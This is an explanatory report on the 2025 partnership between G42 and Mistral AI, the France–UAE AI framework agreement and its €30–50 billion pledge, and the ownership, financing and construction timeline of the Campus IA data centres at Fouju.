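# The 2025 agreement between G42 and Mistral AI, and Emirati money in French AI

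## Who are G42 and Mistral AI, and what had France and the UAE agreed before their deal?

On 20 May 2025 G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models, announced that they would build AI platforms and infrastructure together. Abu Dhabi is the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and holds most of the country's oil wealth. The companies made the announcement alongside Choose France, the French government's annual summit for foreign investors. Writers often misdate it to the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France and the UAE had signed a framework agreement a few days before that February summit, but neither company was a signatory.

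Mistral's agreement with G42 is easy to confuse with its dealings with MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that is not a party to that agreement. According to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025), MGX formed a venture on 19 May with Mistral, the chipmaker Nvidia and the French public investment bank Bpifrance to build data centres near Paris. G42 is not a partner in this venture, called Campus IA. Journalists have also reported talks in which MGX would buy shares in Mistral.

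### The two companies

Mistral was the younger and much smaller of the two companies. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in Paris in 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, had been a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Lample and Lacroix had worked at Meta. The company became known for open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters the developer publishes. A bank or a ministry can download such a model, run it on its own machines and train it further on its own documents, without sending any data to Mistral. However, Mistral keeps the parameters of some commercial models private and sells access to those models. It also runs a chat assistant called Le Chat.

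Business France's *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), a government brochure for the February summit, lists Mistral's valuation as €6 billion and its fundraising as €1.2 billion. French politicians treat Mistral as a national champion, but much of its capital was already foreign. Three American venture capital firms, Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, had led its main funding rounds, and both Bpifrance and Nvidia held shares. Microsoft invested $16 million in early 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*.

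G42 is a holding company with businesses in cloud computing, data centres, healthcare and satellite data. It had about 25,000 employees in 2024. It started in 2018 under the Royal Group, a conglomerate that belongs to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser, a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the UAE's president. Peng Xiao is G42's chief executive.

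Three outside shareholders joined over four years:

- Mubadala, an investment company that the Abu Dhabi government owns, came first, in 2020. As Khan, in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*, explained, it paid for a minority stake by handing over two of its companies, the IT services firm Injazat and the data-centre operator Khazna.
- The American private equity firm Silver Lake invested in 2021. Silver Lake (2021) kept the terms private, but Middle East AI News gives the sum as $800 million. Egon Durban, its co-chief executive, took a board seat.
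- Microsoft (2024) announced in April 2024 that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake, more than ninety times what it had put into Mistral. Its president, Brad Smith, joined the board. Microsoft paired the purchase with a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security, at a time when Washington was worried about G42's links to China.

G42 rarely publishes figures about its equity, so it is unclear how the shares are divided among these owners. Middle East AI News judged that G42's main funding had always come from within the UAE.

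Two G42 companies are involved in the agreement with Mistral. Core42 handles AI infrastructure, and Inception makes AI platforms and products. In 2023 Inception released Jais, an open-weight Arabic language model, with the chip company Cerebras and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. According to Cabral's *Abu Dhabi's G42 and France's Mistral AI team up for AI infrastructure*, G42 merged Inception into Core42 in 2023. But G42 and Mistral named the two separately in May 2025, so Inception was presumably working under its own name again by then.

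### G42, MGX and Mubadala

The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, an Abu Dhabi government body, created MGX in March 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to G42's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. MGX's purpose is to invest in AI infrastructure, semiconductors, and AI models and applications, both in the UAE and abroad. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs the council, called MGX "a UAE national champion" at its launch.

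He chairs MGX as well. The launch announcement gave the names of four directors besides him:

- Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the chief executive of Mubadala, as vice-chairman
- Jassem Al Zaabi, a senior Abu Dhabi finance official
- Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42
- Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, who left a senior post at Mubadala to run MGX

All of them except Al Idrissi also sit on G42's board. Sheikh Tahnoon, Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Xiao were members when Silver Lake invested in 2021 and were still members at the end of 2025, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*.

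The organisations also own companies together. Mubadala and G42 jointly set up the healthcare company M42 and the satellite company Space42. MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* reported that G42 is the majority owner of Khazna and MGX has a minority stake.

Despite this overlap, the three are separate when it comes to contracts and money. G42 is an operating group that sells computing and software, while MGX is an investor. A promise by G42 to work with Mistral commits none of MGX's capital, and MGX's share of a French data-centre company gives G42 no rights in it. Their funds also come from different places. The Edge Malaysia, citing unnamed people close to the launch, reported that MGX would pursue its own deals with new capital from the Abu Dhabi government, and that the portfolios of Mubadala and G42 would stay as they were. G42 has two American shareholders with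 seats on its board, while the announcement of MGX mentioned no foreign shareholder. But four men sit on both boards, so either organisation is unlikely to make a large move in France without the other knowing.

### The framework agreement of 6 February 2025

Al Mubarak and Bruno Le Maire, then the French economy minister, had already signed a memorandum of understanding on AI. Le Moci, a French foreign-trade magazine, dates it to May 2024. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE and France partner to foster development of global artificial intelligence ecosystem*, it covered most of what came later: data centres and supercomputers, investment in start-ups, the production and purchase of semiconductors, and training. Le Moci called the February agreement the memorandum's first concrete result.

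Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE's president, and Emmanuel Macron watched the signing at the Élysée Palace. Al Mubarak signed for the UAE, this time as chairman of Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, and Éric Lombard, the economy minister, signed for France. According to the fullest official account, the UAE Presidency's *UAE, French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025), the agreement centres on a 1-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in France. It also covers investment in both countries' AI, "leading edge chips offtake", data-centre infrastructure, talent development and "Virtual Data Embassies".

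The industry measures a data centre's compute capacity by the electrical power it can draw, because power limits how many chips it can run. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a nuclear reactor. The think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025) argued that France should aim for at least 5 to 6 GW of AI computing by 2028, which would be a tenth of American capacity. The campus would provide a fifth of that target, or slightly less. "Offtake" is a term from commodity trading for an agreement to buy a producer's future output, in this case advanced AI chips.

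Neither government's account defines a virtual data embassy. The ordinary meaning of "data embassy" comes from Estonia, which keeps copies of vital state records in a data centre in Luxembourg. A treaty gives that site protections like those of a diplomatic mission, so the data stay under Estonian control. "Virtual" probably means that a state would get similar legal protection for space on a shared cloud, without premises of its own. If so, Emirati data could be stored in a French data centre under Emirati law, and French data could be stored in Abu Dhabi under French law.

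According to the UAE Presidency, the data embassies would "enable sovereign AI and cloud infrastructure in both countries". Sovereignty here means legal control over data and systems wherever they are. The usual meaning of sovereign AI, which is AI that a state or its firms can run without depending on foreign suppliers, doesn't quite fit, because each country would rely on the other's buildings and electricity, and both would buy chips designed abroad.

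Most of the commitments on the list were not very firm. The New Arab's *France, UAE agree to develop 1 gigawatt AI data centre* (2025) quotes the joint statement, in which the two presidents "committed to exploring collaborations on projects and investments", which does not oblige anyone to spend anything. The wording on the campus is a little stronger, and the French wording is stronger than the Emirati. The UAE Presidency wrote of "targeting investment" in it. In the French Foreign Ministry's *UAE* (2025), a note on a call between the two foreign ministers, the agreement "provides for investments by a consortium of French-Emirati 'champions'". The governments had not chosen a site, but they promised to announce the first investments at Choose France.

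### What each side wanted

France had electricity and land to offer and wanted capital. In his speech on the first day of the summit, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) told investors that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of power the year before. It could therefore supply many data centres without taking electricity from its own firms and households. He said that nuclear plants produced more than 75% of French electricity (DCD's *France and UAE to invest billions into 1GW European AI data center* gives 65%), and that the state had found 35 sites for data centres. According to Business France's brochure, some of these could take projects of up to 1 GW. Macron also wanted France to narrow its gap with the leading AI powers, and he welcomed American, Chinese and Indian partners "whatever the geopolitics will be".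 He urged European companies to buy European AI, and mentioned Mistral's new contract with Peugeot and Citroën. He therefore wanted foreign money for the infrastructure and European customers for the models. These aims are compatible as long as the owners of the infrastructure don't mind who uses it.

Emirati officials were less specific about their reasons. In May 2025, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strategic partnership focused on future* (2025) referred to a vague "shared ambition of becoming strategic partners in AI". Abu Dhabi was clearer about the purpose of MGX, which was to invest in infrastructure, chips and AI models through partnerships around the world, and to help make the UAE a home for technology talent. The framework agreement has an item for each of these. An opinion piece in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, The National's *The UAE and France are pioneering the future of AI*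 (2025), argued for France in particular, citing its affordable low-carbon power, skilled engineers and nearly 1,000 AI start-ups. Cooperation on talent had already begun when École Polytechnique, the French engineering school, signed a research and training agreement with MBZUAI on 5 February, the day before the presidents met.

### The €30–50 billion

The headline figure came from the French presidency, which said the campus, with up to 1 GW of capacity, "represents investments of 30 to 50 billion euros", according to an AFP report in Fortune, *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025). In another version of the AFP report, This is Beirut's *UAE to Invest Up to 50 Billion Euros in France* (2025), the presidency calls this an "order of magnitude". The New Arab printed the same range in dollars, probably by mistake. The UAE Presidency's account contains no figure.

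The French foreign ministry expected a consortium of French and Emirati companies to fund the campus, so some of the €30–50 billion was likely to be French from the beginning, although both headlines present the UAE as the investor. DCD, a trade publication on data centres, named MGX as one member of the consortium. The quoted words give the cost of the campus but not who would pay for it, and AFP's reports don't give the French and Emirati shares.

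The range is believable if it includes the chips. Groupe d'études géopolitiques estimated that its target of 5 to 6 GW for France would cost €250–300 billion, or about €50 billion per gigawatt. The Canadian investor Brookfield expected a French site of up to 1 GW to cost a little over €10 billion, presumably for buildings and power without most of the computing equipment. Including the chips can therefore raise the price of the same campus from €10 billion to €50 billion, and the tenant often buys them rather than the landlord.

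Four days after the signing, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, from French and foreign sources. The Emirati pledge of €30 billion to €50 billion made up between 28% and 46% of that. Stargardter, who listed some of the pledges for Reuters, wrote that Emirati financing "could hit 50 billion euros in the years ahead". Brookfield came next with €20 billion, and then the cloud company Fluidstack with a first phase of €10 billion. Amazon's planned €6 billion by 2031 included €1.2 billion it had already pledged at Choose France the previous May. The pledges on the Reuters list add up to about €98 billion if the UAE's is counted as €50 billion, or about €78 billion if it is counted as €30 billion. The list was incomplete, so these sums are only suggestive, but the government probably used the top of the range to reach its total.

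By May the lower figure had disappeared. In its press kit for the Choose France summit, *8e édition du Sommet Choose France* (2025), the French Foreign Ministry wrote that the framework agreement "prévoit jusqu'à 50 Md€ d'investissements" (provides for up to €50 billion of investment). The government was now presenting as a term of the agreement what the presidency had given in February as a rough price for one campus.

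## What did G42 and Mistral agree, and what has come of it?

The companies issued their joint statement on 20 May 2025, and Cabral reported it that day, but some copies carry a later date. G42 (2025) released the text through PR Newswire on 22 May without changing the words "today announced", so a reader relying on that copy will date the agreement two days late. The more common mistake is to date it to the February summit, probably because the companies tied their partnership to AI agreements that Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed and Macron had supported "in February 2025". They meant the framework agreement, but a hurried reader could take this as the date of the partnership.

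Neither company has published the contract, so the press release is the only public source for its terms. The Abu Dhabi government's media office also promoted the deal, but its nearly identical version gives no further terms.

### What the companies said they would do

In the release, G42 gave Core42 and Inception their usual roles, while Mistral would contribute its research and open-weight models. This probably meant that Core42 would run Mistral's models in its data centres and Inception would build products on them.

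The companies then listed four kinds of work that the partnership "spans":

- Model training could mean that Mistral rents Core42's chips to train its own models. It could also mean that the companies train a model together, such as one that is good at Arabic. The first is an ordinary purchase, while the second would give them a shared product and a question about who owns it.
- AI agents are programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps and operates other software as it goes. Inception would presumably build these for its customers.
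- Infrastructure development means data centres and the equipment in them. The companies gave no hint of whether they would build in the UAE, in France or somewhere else.
- Industry-specific applications are products for one line of business. G42 had agreed in 2023 to use OpenAI's models in finance, energy, healthcare and public services, according to Cabral, so these were the likely fields for Mistral too.

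G42 and Mistral named Europe, the Middle East and the Global South as the regions for their agreement. By Cabral's definition of the Global South, that covers nearly everywhere except North America, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

In the most definite clause, the companies wrote that they would integrate Mistral's platform with G42's "AI stack", the layers of technology that G42 sells, from chips to applications. A Core42 customer could then choose a Mistral model from a menu, and an Inception product could use one in the background. The companies said they would do this with "technical autonomy and IP governance" but defined neither phrase. Technical autonomy probably means that each company's system would keep working if the other withdrew. IP governance would be a set of rules about who owns what, such as a Mistral model that Inception had trained further on a hospital's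 records. Such rules would matter less for Mistral's open-weight models, whose licences already let other people adapt them, than for its private commercial ones.

G42's Peng Xiao said the partnership "balances sovereignty with interoperability" but didn't explain what he meant by sovereignty. It most likely means that each side keeps control of its own technology and that customers can keep their data in their own country.

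The companies agreed only to "explore" two other items. The first is ways to promote each other's products in their existing markets and in new ones. For example, Mistral might recommend Core42's data centres to a European bank, and G42 might sell Mistral's commercial models in the Gulf. The second is for Mistral to work with MBZUAI on research into large models, on training people and on turning research into products. Eric Xing, the university's president, added energy efficiency and safety to the subjects. Cabral wrote that Mistral "will collaborate" with MBZUAI, which is firmer than the wording of the release.

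It is hard to hold the companies even to the clauses that contain "will", because no outsider could tell whether they had "brought together" their abilities. Outsiders can, however, check whether Mistral's models have appeared on G42's platforms.

### What they left out

The release doesn't contain:

- a price, or any sum that either company would spend
- a purchase of shares by either company in the other (the reported talks about Mistral shares involve MGX, not G42)
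- the compute capacity or location of any data centre
- the name of a single Mistral model
- a timetable, or the length of the agreement
- a statement on whether either company could make similar deals with the other's competitors

The companies also didn't say what type of document they had signed, calling it a partnership, an alliance and an agreement. G42 has been more precise about other deals. In February 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the consultancy Publicis Sapient "to explore the creation of a joint venture", according to Mid-East.Info's *G42 and Publicis Sapient to Explore AI-First Services Joint Venture* (2026). Such a memorandum is usually a non-binding record of intentions. The agreement with Mistral reads like one, but the companies may have signed something firmer and kept the details private.

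### What has happened since

Eighteen months later, there is no public sign of a joint model, a shared customer, a jointly built data centre, or a research project between Mistral and MBZUAI. Mistral's models have appeared on Compass, Core42's service that gives businesses access to many developers' models through a single connection. Core42's *Compass Brochure Download* (2026) lists Mistral as a supplier alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but Mistral was already a supplier before the partnership. The table draws on Core42's *2024 Changelog* (2024), *2025 Changelog* (2025) and *2026 Changelog* (2026).

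| Date | Mistral's models on Compass |
|---|---|
| 31 July 2024 | Core42 adds Mistral 7B |
| 2 September 2024 | Core42 adds Mixtral 8x7B |
| 20 May 2025 | *G42 and Mistral announce their partnership* |
| 14 November 2025 | Core42 adds Mistral Document AI |
| 7 April 2026 | Mistral 7B gains function calling |
| 8 April 2026 | Core42 adds Mistral Small 3.2 and retires Mixtral 8x7B |

Qualcomm (2024) reported that the two older models were running on its chips in Core42's UAE data centres by October 2024, before the 2025 partnership. Only the two later additions could have resulted from the partnership, and the evidence for either is weak.

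Mistral Document AI, which extracts text and images from scanned documents, is the better candidate. Mistral sells its document-reading models as a service, so Core42 presumably needed a commercial licence. It could have got one from Mistral under the partnership, or through Microsoft's cloud, which it uses to run some of the other models on Compass. *Models*, Core42's list of where each model runs, gives the location of Mistral Document AI as "Global" and that of the two older Mistral models as the UAE. Customers' documents may therefore leave the country, even though the partnership advertises sovereignty.

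Core42 didn't need a partnership to offer Mistral Small 3.2, because Mistral released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone host the model and charge for it. Core42 added it about ten months after its release. Three weeks later, Mistral deprecated it and told developers to use Mistral Small 4 instead, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3.2*. The newer models in Mistral AI's *Models Overview* include Small 4, Medium 3.5 and the document reader OCR 4. Core42 listed none of them in late November 2026, although one would expect a close partner to get new models early.

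Progress on agents was slow too. In August 2025, Core42 made Compass work with OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, with support for every chat model except Mistral's two. Most agents depend on function calling, which lets a model operate other software. Mistral 7B gained this ability eleven months after the companies named agents as an area for joint work.

Core42 has also taken models from many other developers. Its *Overview* lists 53 models on Compass, of which three are Mistral's and about half are OpenAI's. Between the announcement and the end of November 2026, Core42 added two Mistral models, four from Anthropic and a dozen from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. The Chinese models are the most useful comparison with Mistral's, because many of them are open-weight and Core42 runs most of them in the UAE, which is the role Mistral was best placed to fill.

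In April 2026 Core42 added an Arabic model, now called Seraj, to Compass. It is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rather than a Mistral model, although an Arabic model would have been an obvious joint project for G42 and Mistral. Inception supplied specialist data for Seraj. Earlier that month, Core42 had retired the 30-billion-parameter version of Jais, Inception's own Arabic model, from Compass.

MBZUAI has also worked on other projects. In September 2025, Core42 added the university's reasoning model, K2 Think, and credited it to MBZUAI alone. The following month, the university launched a research programme with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at a signing ceremony (Park, 2025, *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and MBZUAI launch international collaboration*). Mistral and MBZUAI have announced nothing comparable together.

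The partnership may still be active. Inception may use Mistral's models inside products without saying so, and ministries often want their suppliers to keep quiet. Mistral could be renting Core42's chips under a private contract. Joint research can also take longer than eighteen months to produce a paper. But the companies called their partnership "a flagship of bilateral cooperation", and both governments would have welcomed a public success. Their silence is fairly good evidence that no large joint product has reached customers. It is much weaker evidence about rented chips or early research, which they would have had less reason to publicise.

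### Mistral's agreement with HUMAIN

On 24 August 2026 Mistral announced a "strategic collaboration" with HUMAIN, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025. HUMAIN is in some ways the Saudi counterpart of G42, as both build data centres and sell AI to governments and businesses. Mistral's announcement, *Mistral x HUMAIN*, covers many of the same topics as the May 2025 release.

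| | With G42, May 2025 | With HUMAIN, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No figure | "Hundreds of millions of Euros" |
| Models | Training in general | Cybersecurity and voice first; plans for frontier models that do well in Arabic |
| Data centres | "Infrastructure development", no sites | Mistral will explore using HUMAIN's |
| Sales | Explore promoting each other's products | Plan a joint sales strategy for regulated industries |
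| Region | Europe, the Middle East, the Global South | Saudi Arabia and the wider Middle East |
| University research | Explore work with MBZUAI | None |
| Shares, timetable, exclusivity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The HUMAIN agreement is narrower, so it is easier to check. In a year or two it will be clear whether there is a Mistral model that does well in Arabic, or a voice model for Saudi customers. The companies defined sovereign AI as AI that keeps "data, intelligence, compute, and operations under the customer's control". This definition makes the customer sovereign rather than the state, and that customer may be a bank or a telephone company.

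Mistral wrote that its deal with HUMAIN "represents a collaboration in the hundreds of millions of Euros", without saying who would pay whom, for what, or over how many years. HUMAIN might pay Mistral to develop models, Mistral might pay HUMAIN for computing, or the figure might cover both. The announcement ends with a disclaimer that results may differ because of "subsequent commercial agreements", so the companies probably still had contracts to negotiate. Mistral promised only to explore work on data centres, as it had promised G42 only to explore joint promotion.

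### G42's deal with OpenAI and ADNOC

On 2 November 2026, G42 signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI, a competitor of Mistral, and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, to use AI agents across ADNOC's business. Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, reported that OpenAI would supply the models and Frontier, its platform for building and managing agents. ADNOC would supply its industrial data, and G42 would provide computing inside the UAE. The agents will first be used to plan the development of oil and gas fields. ADNOC believes the system could produce a plan in hours instead of months, with human experts still overseeing major decisions. The partners later want to connect production and refining with sales and trading. They gave no price or launch date for the system.

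Like the work G42 and Mistral described in May 2025, this involves agents and an industry-specific application running on G42's infrastructure. It also has a named customer and a first task. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that Mubadala, a shareholder in G42, was also involved in OpenAI's business in Abu Dhabi that day.

ADNOC's earlier system, ENERGYai, already used OpenAI's models, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, so OpenAI did not take ADNOC away from Mistral. Switching to Mistral would have meant leaving a supplier ADNOC already knew. The Abu Dhabi company AIQ developed ENERGYai with ADNOC's experts, in collaboration with G42 and Microsoft. The first working version was due in mid-2025, around the time of the Mistral announcement. G42 is also building OpenAI's Stargate data centre in the UAE.

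### Exclusivity and priority

If the agreement of May 2025 contained an exclusivity clause, it must have been a narrow one. The best evidence is the HUMAIN deal, which commits Mistral to developing models and seeking customers in the Middle East with a direct rival of G42. The ADNOC deal is weaker evidence, because any sensible contract would have made an exception for G42's existing work with OpenAI and Microsoft. G42 has also taken on new partners. In October 2025 Inception signed a memorandum with Brain Co., a Silicon Valley company, to develop AI products together (Inception, 2025), a role similar to the one it had in the Mistral agreement. A year later G42 gained another French AI partner when it signed a memorandum with AMI Labs, AI researcher Yann LeCun's company, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026). AMI has its headquarters in Paris and had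 raised $1.03 billion by March 2026, as Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported.

G42 treats Mistral as one supplier among many, and OpenAI as a far more important one. Mistral probably could not change this, since OpenAI has stronger models and its long-standing backer, Microsoft, owns part of G42. It is harder to tell how Mistral ranks G42 against HUMAIN, its other Gulf partner. Mistral stated a value for the HUMAIN deal and chose specific subjects for it, including the Arabic models that it might have made with Inception. But in August 2026 the HUMAIN deal was also mostly plans.

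## Where has the Emirati money promised to France gone?

The only large Emirati investment that outsiders can trace to the February 2025 pledge is MGX's stake in Campus IA, a company that plans to build a group of data centres at Fouju, a village about 45 km south-east of Paris. By autumn 2026 Campus IA had land, a grid contract and permits for the first three. MGX hasn't published how much it has paid in, but the sum must be a small part of the €30–50 billion, because construction has barely begun.

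### Who owns Campus IA

MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announced their joint venture, Campus IA, on 19 May 2025, but the last three did not become shareholders until December. *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France’s flagship “sovereign” data center project* (Petitjean, 2026) traces the ownership through the French company register. Campus IA began in April 2025 as a shell company in central Paris, and by June MGX was its sole shareholder. The company raised more capital from the four partners in March 2026. Petitjean worked out their shares from partly redacted filings: 70% for MGX, 25% for Bpifrance, 4% for Nvidia and 1% for Mistral.

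Sworn testimony supports this account of the ownership, though not the exact percentages. Thierry Sommelet, who represents Bpifrance on Campus IA's board, told a parliamentary inquiry on 21 April 2026 that MGX was the majority shareholder and Bpifrance a minority one (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2026). The shareholders' agreement is confidential, so it is unclear what rights Bpifrance has beyond its board seat.

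If Petitjean's dates are right, residents received a slightly misleading account of the ownership. Campus IA's *Dossier de concertation publique* (2025), which the developers wrote for a public consultation that October and November, presented all four partners as shareholders when only MGX was registered as one. The others had presumably agreed to join by then, so the difference may not have mattered much in practice, but foreign ownership was one of the things residents were arguing about.

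### What the company pays for

Campus IA works more like a business-park developer than a cloud company. Sommelet said it buys the land and arranges the grid connection and building permits. It will then sell plots to data-centre developers, partly for cash and partly for stakes in their projects, and those developers will find their own customers. In the dossier, Campus IA also planned to build the shared roads, water pipes and fibre links, and to charge the occupants for energy, security and maintenance.

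The environmental permits allow three subsidiaries, Campus AI SPV1, SPV2 and SPV4, to operate one data centre each. An SPV, or special-purpose vehicle, is a company created to own and finance a single project, so each building can have its own investors. Petitjean counted thirteen affiliated companies at Campus IA's address, and the developers plan eleven to thirteen data centres, so there may be roughly one company per building.

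More Emirati money could arrive through Khazna, the data-centre operator that G42 controls. Sommelet expected Khazna to run part of the Fouju site. G42 could then have a business there without owning a share of Campus IA, and this would be separate from its agreement with Mistral.

However, much of the money will probably come from elsewhere. When Sommelet studied the business plan in 2025, he and his colleagues worried that the site would have too few customers. By April 2026 they had requests for three to four times what it could supply, mostly from American customers. Sommelet said that French companies needed megawatts of computing, while the requests for several hundred megawatts came partly from outside Europe.

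### What the sums cover

The reported investment in the venture was €8.5 billion, although the launch statement that École Polytechnique published contains no figure. For the planned 1.4 GW, €8.5 billion is about €6 billion per gigawatt. The French presidency's February estimate implied €30–50 billion per gigawatt, five to eight times as much.

The developers' dossier explains most of the gap. It puts the cost of the whole site at about €50 billion, including servers and chips, and the first phase at about €8 billion. The €8.5 billion is therefore almost certainly for the first phase, so dividing it by the capacity of the whole site makes no sense.

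The campus's stated capacity also rose from 1 GW in February to 1.4 GW in May, but the two figures may measure different things. Sommelet told the inquiry that 1 GW of computing equipment corresponds to 1.4 GW of electrical power. The difference mostly covers cooling and electrical losses. If the February figure counted only the computing equipment, the campus has stayed the same size, and its price of €50 billion is at the top of the presidency's range.

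| Sum | Capacity | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|
| €30–50 billion, French presidency, February 2025 | Up to 1 GW | €30–50 billion |
| €50 billion, whole site | 1.4 GW of electrical power | €36 billion |
| €50 billion, whole site | 1 GW of computing equipment | €50 billion |
| €8 billion, first phase | 240 MW, if this is all the phase uses | €33 billion |
| €8 billion, first phase | 700 MW, if the phase uses this much | €11 billion |

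It is less clear whether the €8 billion includes chips, because the developers didn't say how much power the first phase would have. The grid operator will supply 240 MW by the end of 2027, shortly before the first three buildings are due to open. At 240 MW, the first phase would cost almost as much per gigawatt as the whole site, which suggests that chips are included. At 700 MW, it would cost about as much per gigawatt as Brookfield's planned French site, a price that probably excludes most chips. The 240 MW figure fits the timetable better.

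How much of the €50 billion could be Emirati also depends on who buys the computing equipment. At Brookfield's price of roughly €10 billion per gigawatt, the land, buildings and power for 1.4 GW would cost about €14 billion. The other €36 billion would go on computing equipment. If the tenants buy it, most of the €50 billion could come from American technology companies paying for their own servers. Nvidia would probably sell many of the chips, and those sales would be worth far more to it than its 4% stake in the company.

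News of an expansion came in June 2026, with a second site, up to 3 GW of capacity and about €7.5 billion of investment. If the 3 GW includes Fouju, the second site would add 1.6 GW at less than €5 billion per gigawatt. If the 3 GW is for the second site alone, the figure falls to €2.5 billion. Even the higher figure is too little to pay for the chips, and probably too little for all the buildings, so the €7.5 billion is likely to be another first instalment. The grid contract and permits described below are all for Fouju.

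### Mistral as shareholder and as customer

Mistral is the smallest shareholder in Campus IA and its first customer. On 1 June 2026 it secured up to 200 MW of computing capacity there, according to the timeline *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* by Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, the group of municipalities that includes Fouju.

Mistral's roles as shareholder and customer are largely separate. As the owner of 1%, it would receive €1 million if the company paid out €100 million in dividends, and it could not outvote anyone. As a customer, it pays to use capacity, which it could do without owning shares. Its payments would go to the building's owners, which may include Campus IA and therefore MGX. So MGX's investment in the campus puts no capital into Mistral.

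Mistral's 200 MW reservation is large compared with the shareholding. It equals about a seventh of the site's electrical power, or a fifth of its computing capacity if the 200 MW figure covers only the computing equipment. In the second case, Mistral would need about 280 MW including cooling, which is more than the grid operator will supply before 2028, so it would have to wait for part of its capacity.

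At the developers' price for the whole site, 200 MW would cost between €7 billion and €10 billion to build and equip. Mistral will presumably rent much of this rather than buy it. The reservation is for "up to" 200 MW, which suggests that Mistral can take less, and the public timeline gives no price, start date or minimum. Even so, it gives Campus IA a large French customer, whereas Sommelet had expected customers of this size to come mainly from abroad.

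### From consultation to construction

The project has kept close to its original timetable. In May 2025 the partners expected to start building in the second half of 2026 and to open by 2028. The dates in the table come from Brie des Rivières et Châteaux and, for the power supply, from the grid operator RTE (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 October – 23 November 2025 | Public consultation |
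| 26 January 2026 | Grid contract between Campus IA and RTE |
| 30 April – 30 May 2026 | Public inquiry, a legal step before the permits |
| 23 July 2026 | Approval of changes to Fouju's planning rules |
| 29 July 2026 | Environmental permits |
| 28 August 2026 | Building permit for the first phase |
| September 2026 | Listed start of works |
| End of 2027 | 240 MW of power |
| Early 2028 | Opening of three data centres and a training building |
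| Before the end of 2029 | 700 MW of power |

The 700 MW includes the first 240 MW. RTE described the two as successive stages, and in the dossier the developers gave 700 MW as the total for the fast-track connection. The equipment will eventually allow for 1,400 MW, but when the developers wrote the dossier, they had a contract for only the first 700 MW. The rest may require RTE to strengthen the network.

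Large-scale construction has probably not got far, though it is hard to tell how much has been built. Sommelet said in April 2026 that the first works had begun, but the building permit came months later, so he probably meant site preparation. The local timeline gives September 2026 as the start of the first phase, but its summary puts that phase's works in 2027 and 2028. Archaeologists were also due to excavate 15 of the site's roughly 70 hectares until the end of 2026.

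### Pledged, committed and spent

The two sums announced for particular projects, €8.5 billion and €7.5 billion, total €16 billion. This is about a third of the pledge if the pledge is €50 billion, and just over half if it is €30 billion. Both sums are still only plans, and neither is purely Emirati money.

| | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | €30–50 billion | The estimated cost of a campus, for French and Emirati investors together |
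| Announced for projects | About €16 billion | Fouju's first phase and the June 2026 expansion |
| Committed | No public total | Shareholders' capital and the grid contract for 700 MW |
| Spent | No public total | Land, studies, excavations and early works |

According to the dossier, the money will come from the shareholders' capital, further fundraising at key stages and bank loans. If, for example, banks lent 60% of the €8 billion for the first phase and the four shareholders provided the rest, the shareholders would pay €3.2 billion. MGX's 70% of that would be about €2.2 billion, or between 4% and 7% of the pledge. The real figure could be lower if other developers and their customers pay for some of the buildings and chips, or higher if MGX or Khazna invests directly in individual data centres.

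Some Emirati money has almost certainly reached France already. The group of municipalities still owned the land in December 2025, but by April 2026 Sommelet said that Campus IA had bought it. MGX has presumably paid most of the cost of the land, studies and permits, which is small compared with the cost of the data centres. Campus IA can still slow down or shrink the later phases, because it plans to build in step with demand.

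Several people who attended the consultation meetings told Petitjean that the developers refused to discuss the financing or the shareholdings, which they called trade secrets. MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance didn't reply to his questions.

### Objections in Fouju

In June 2026, AFP reported that the project had divided Fouju's 650 inhabitants between hope of economic benefit and fear of disruption (*France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, Terra Daily). Some were worried because the regional environment authority had called the scale of the campus "extraordinary".

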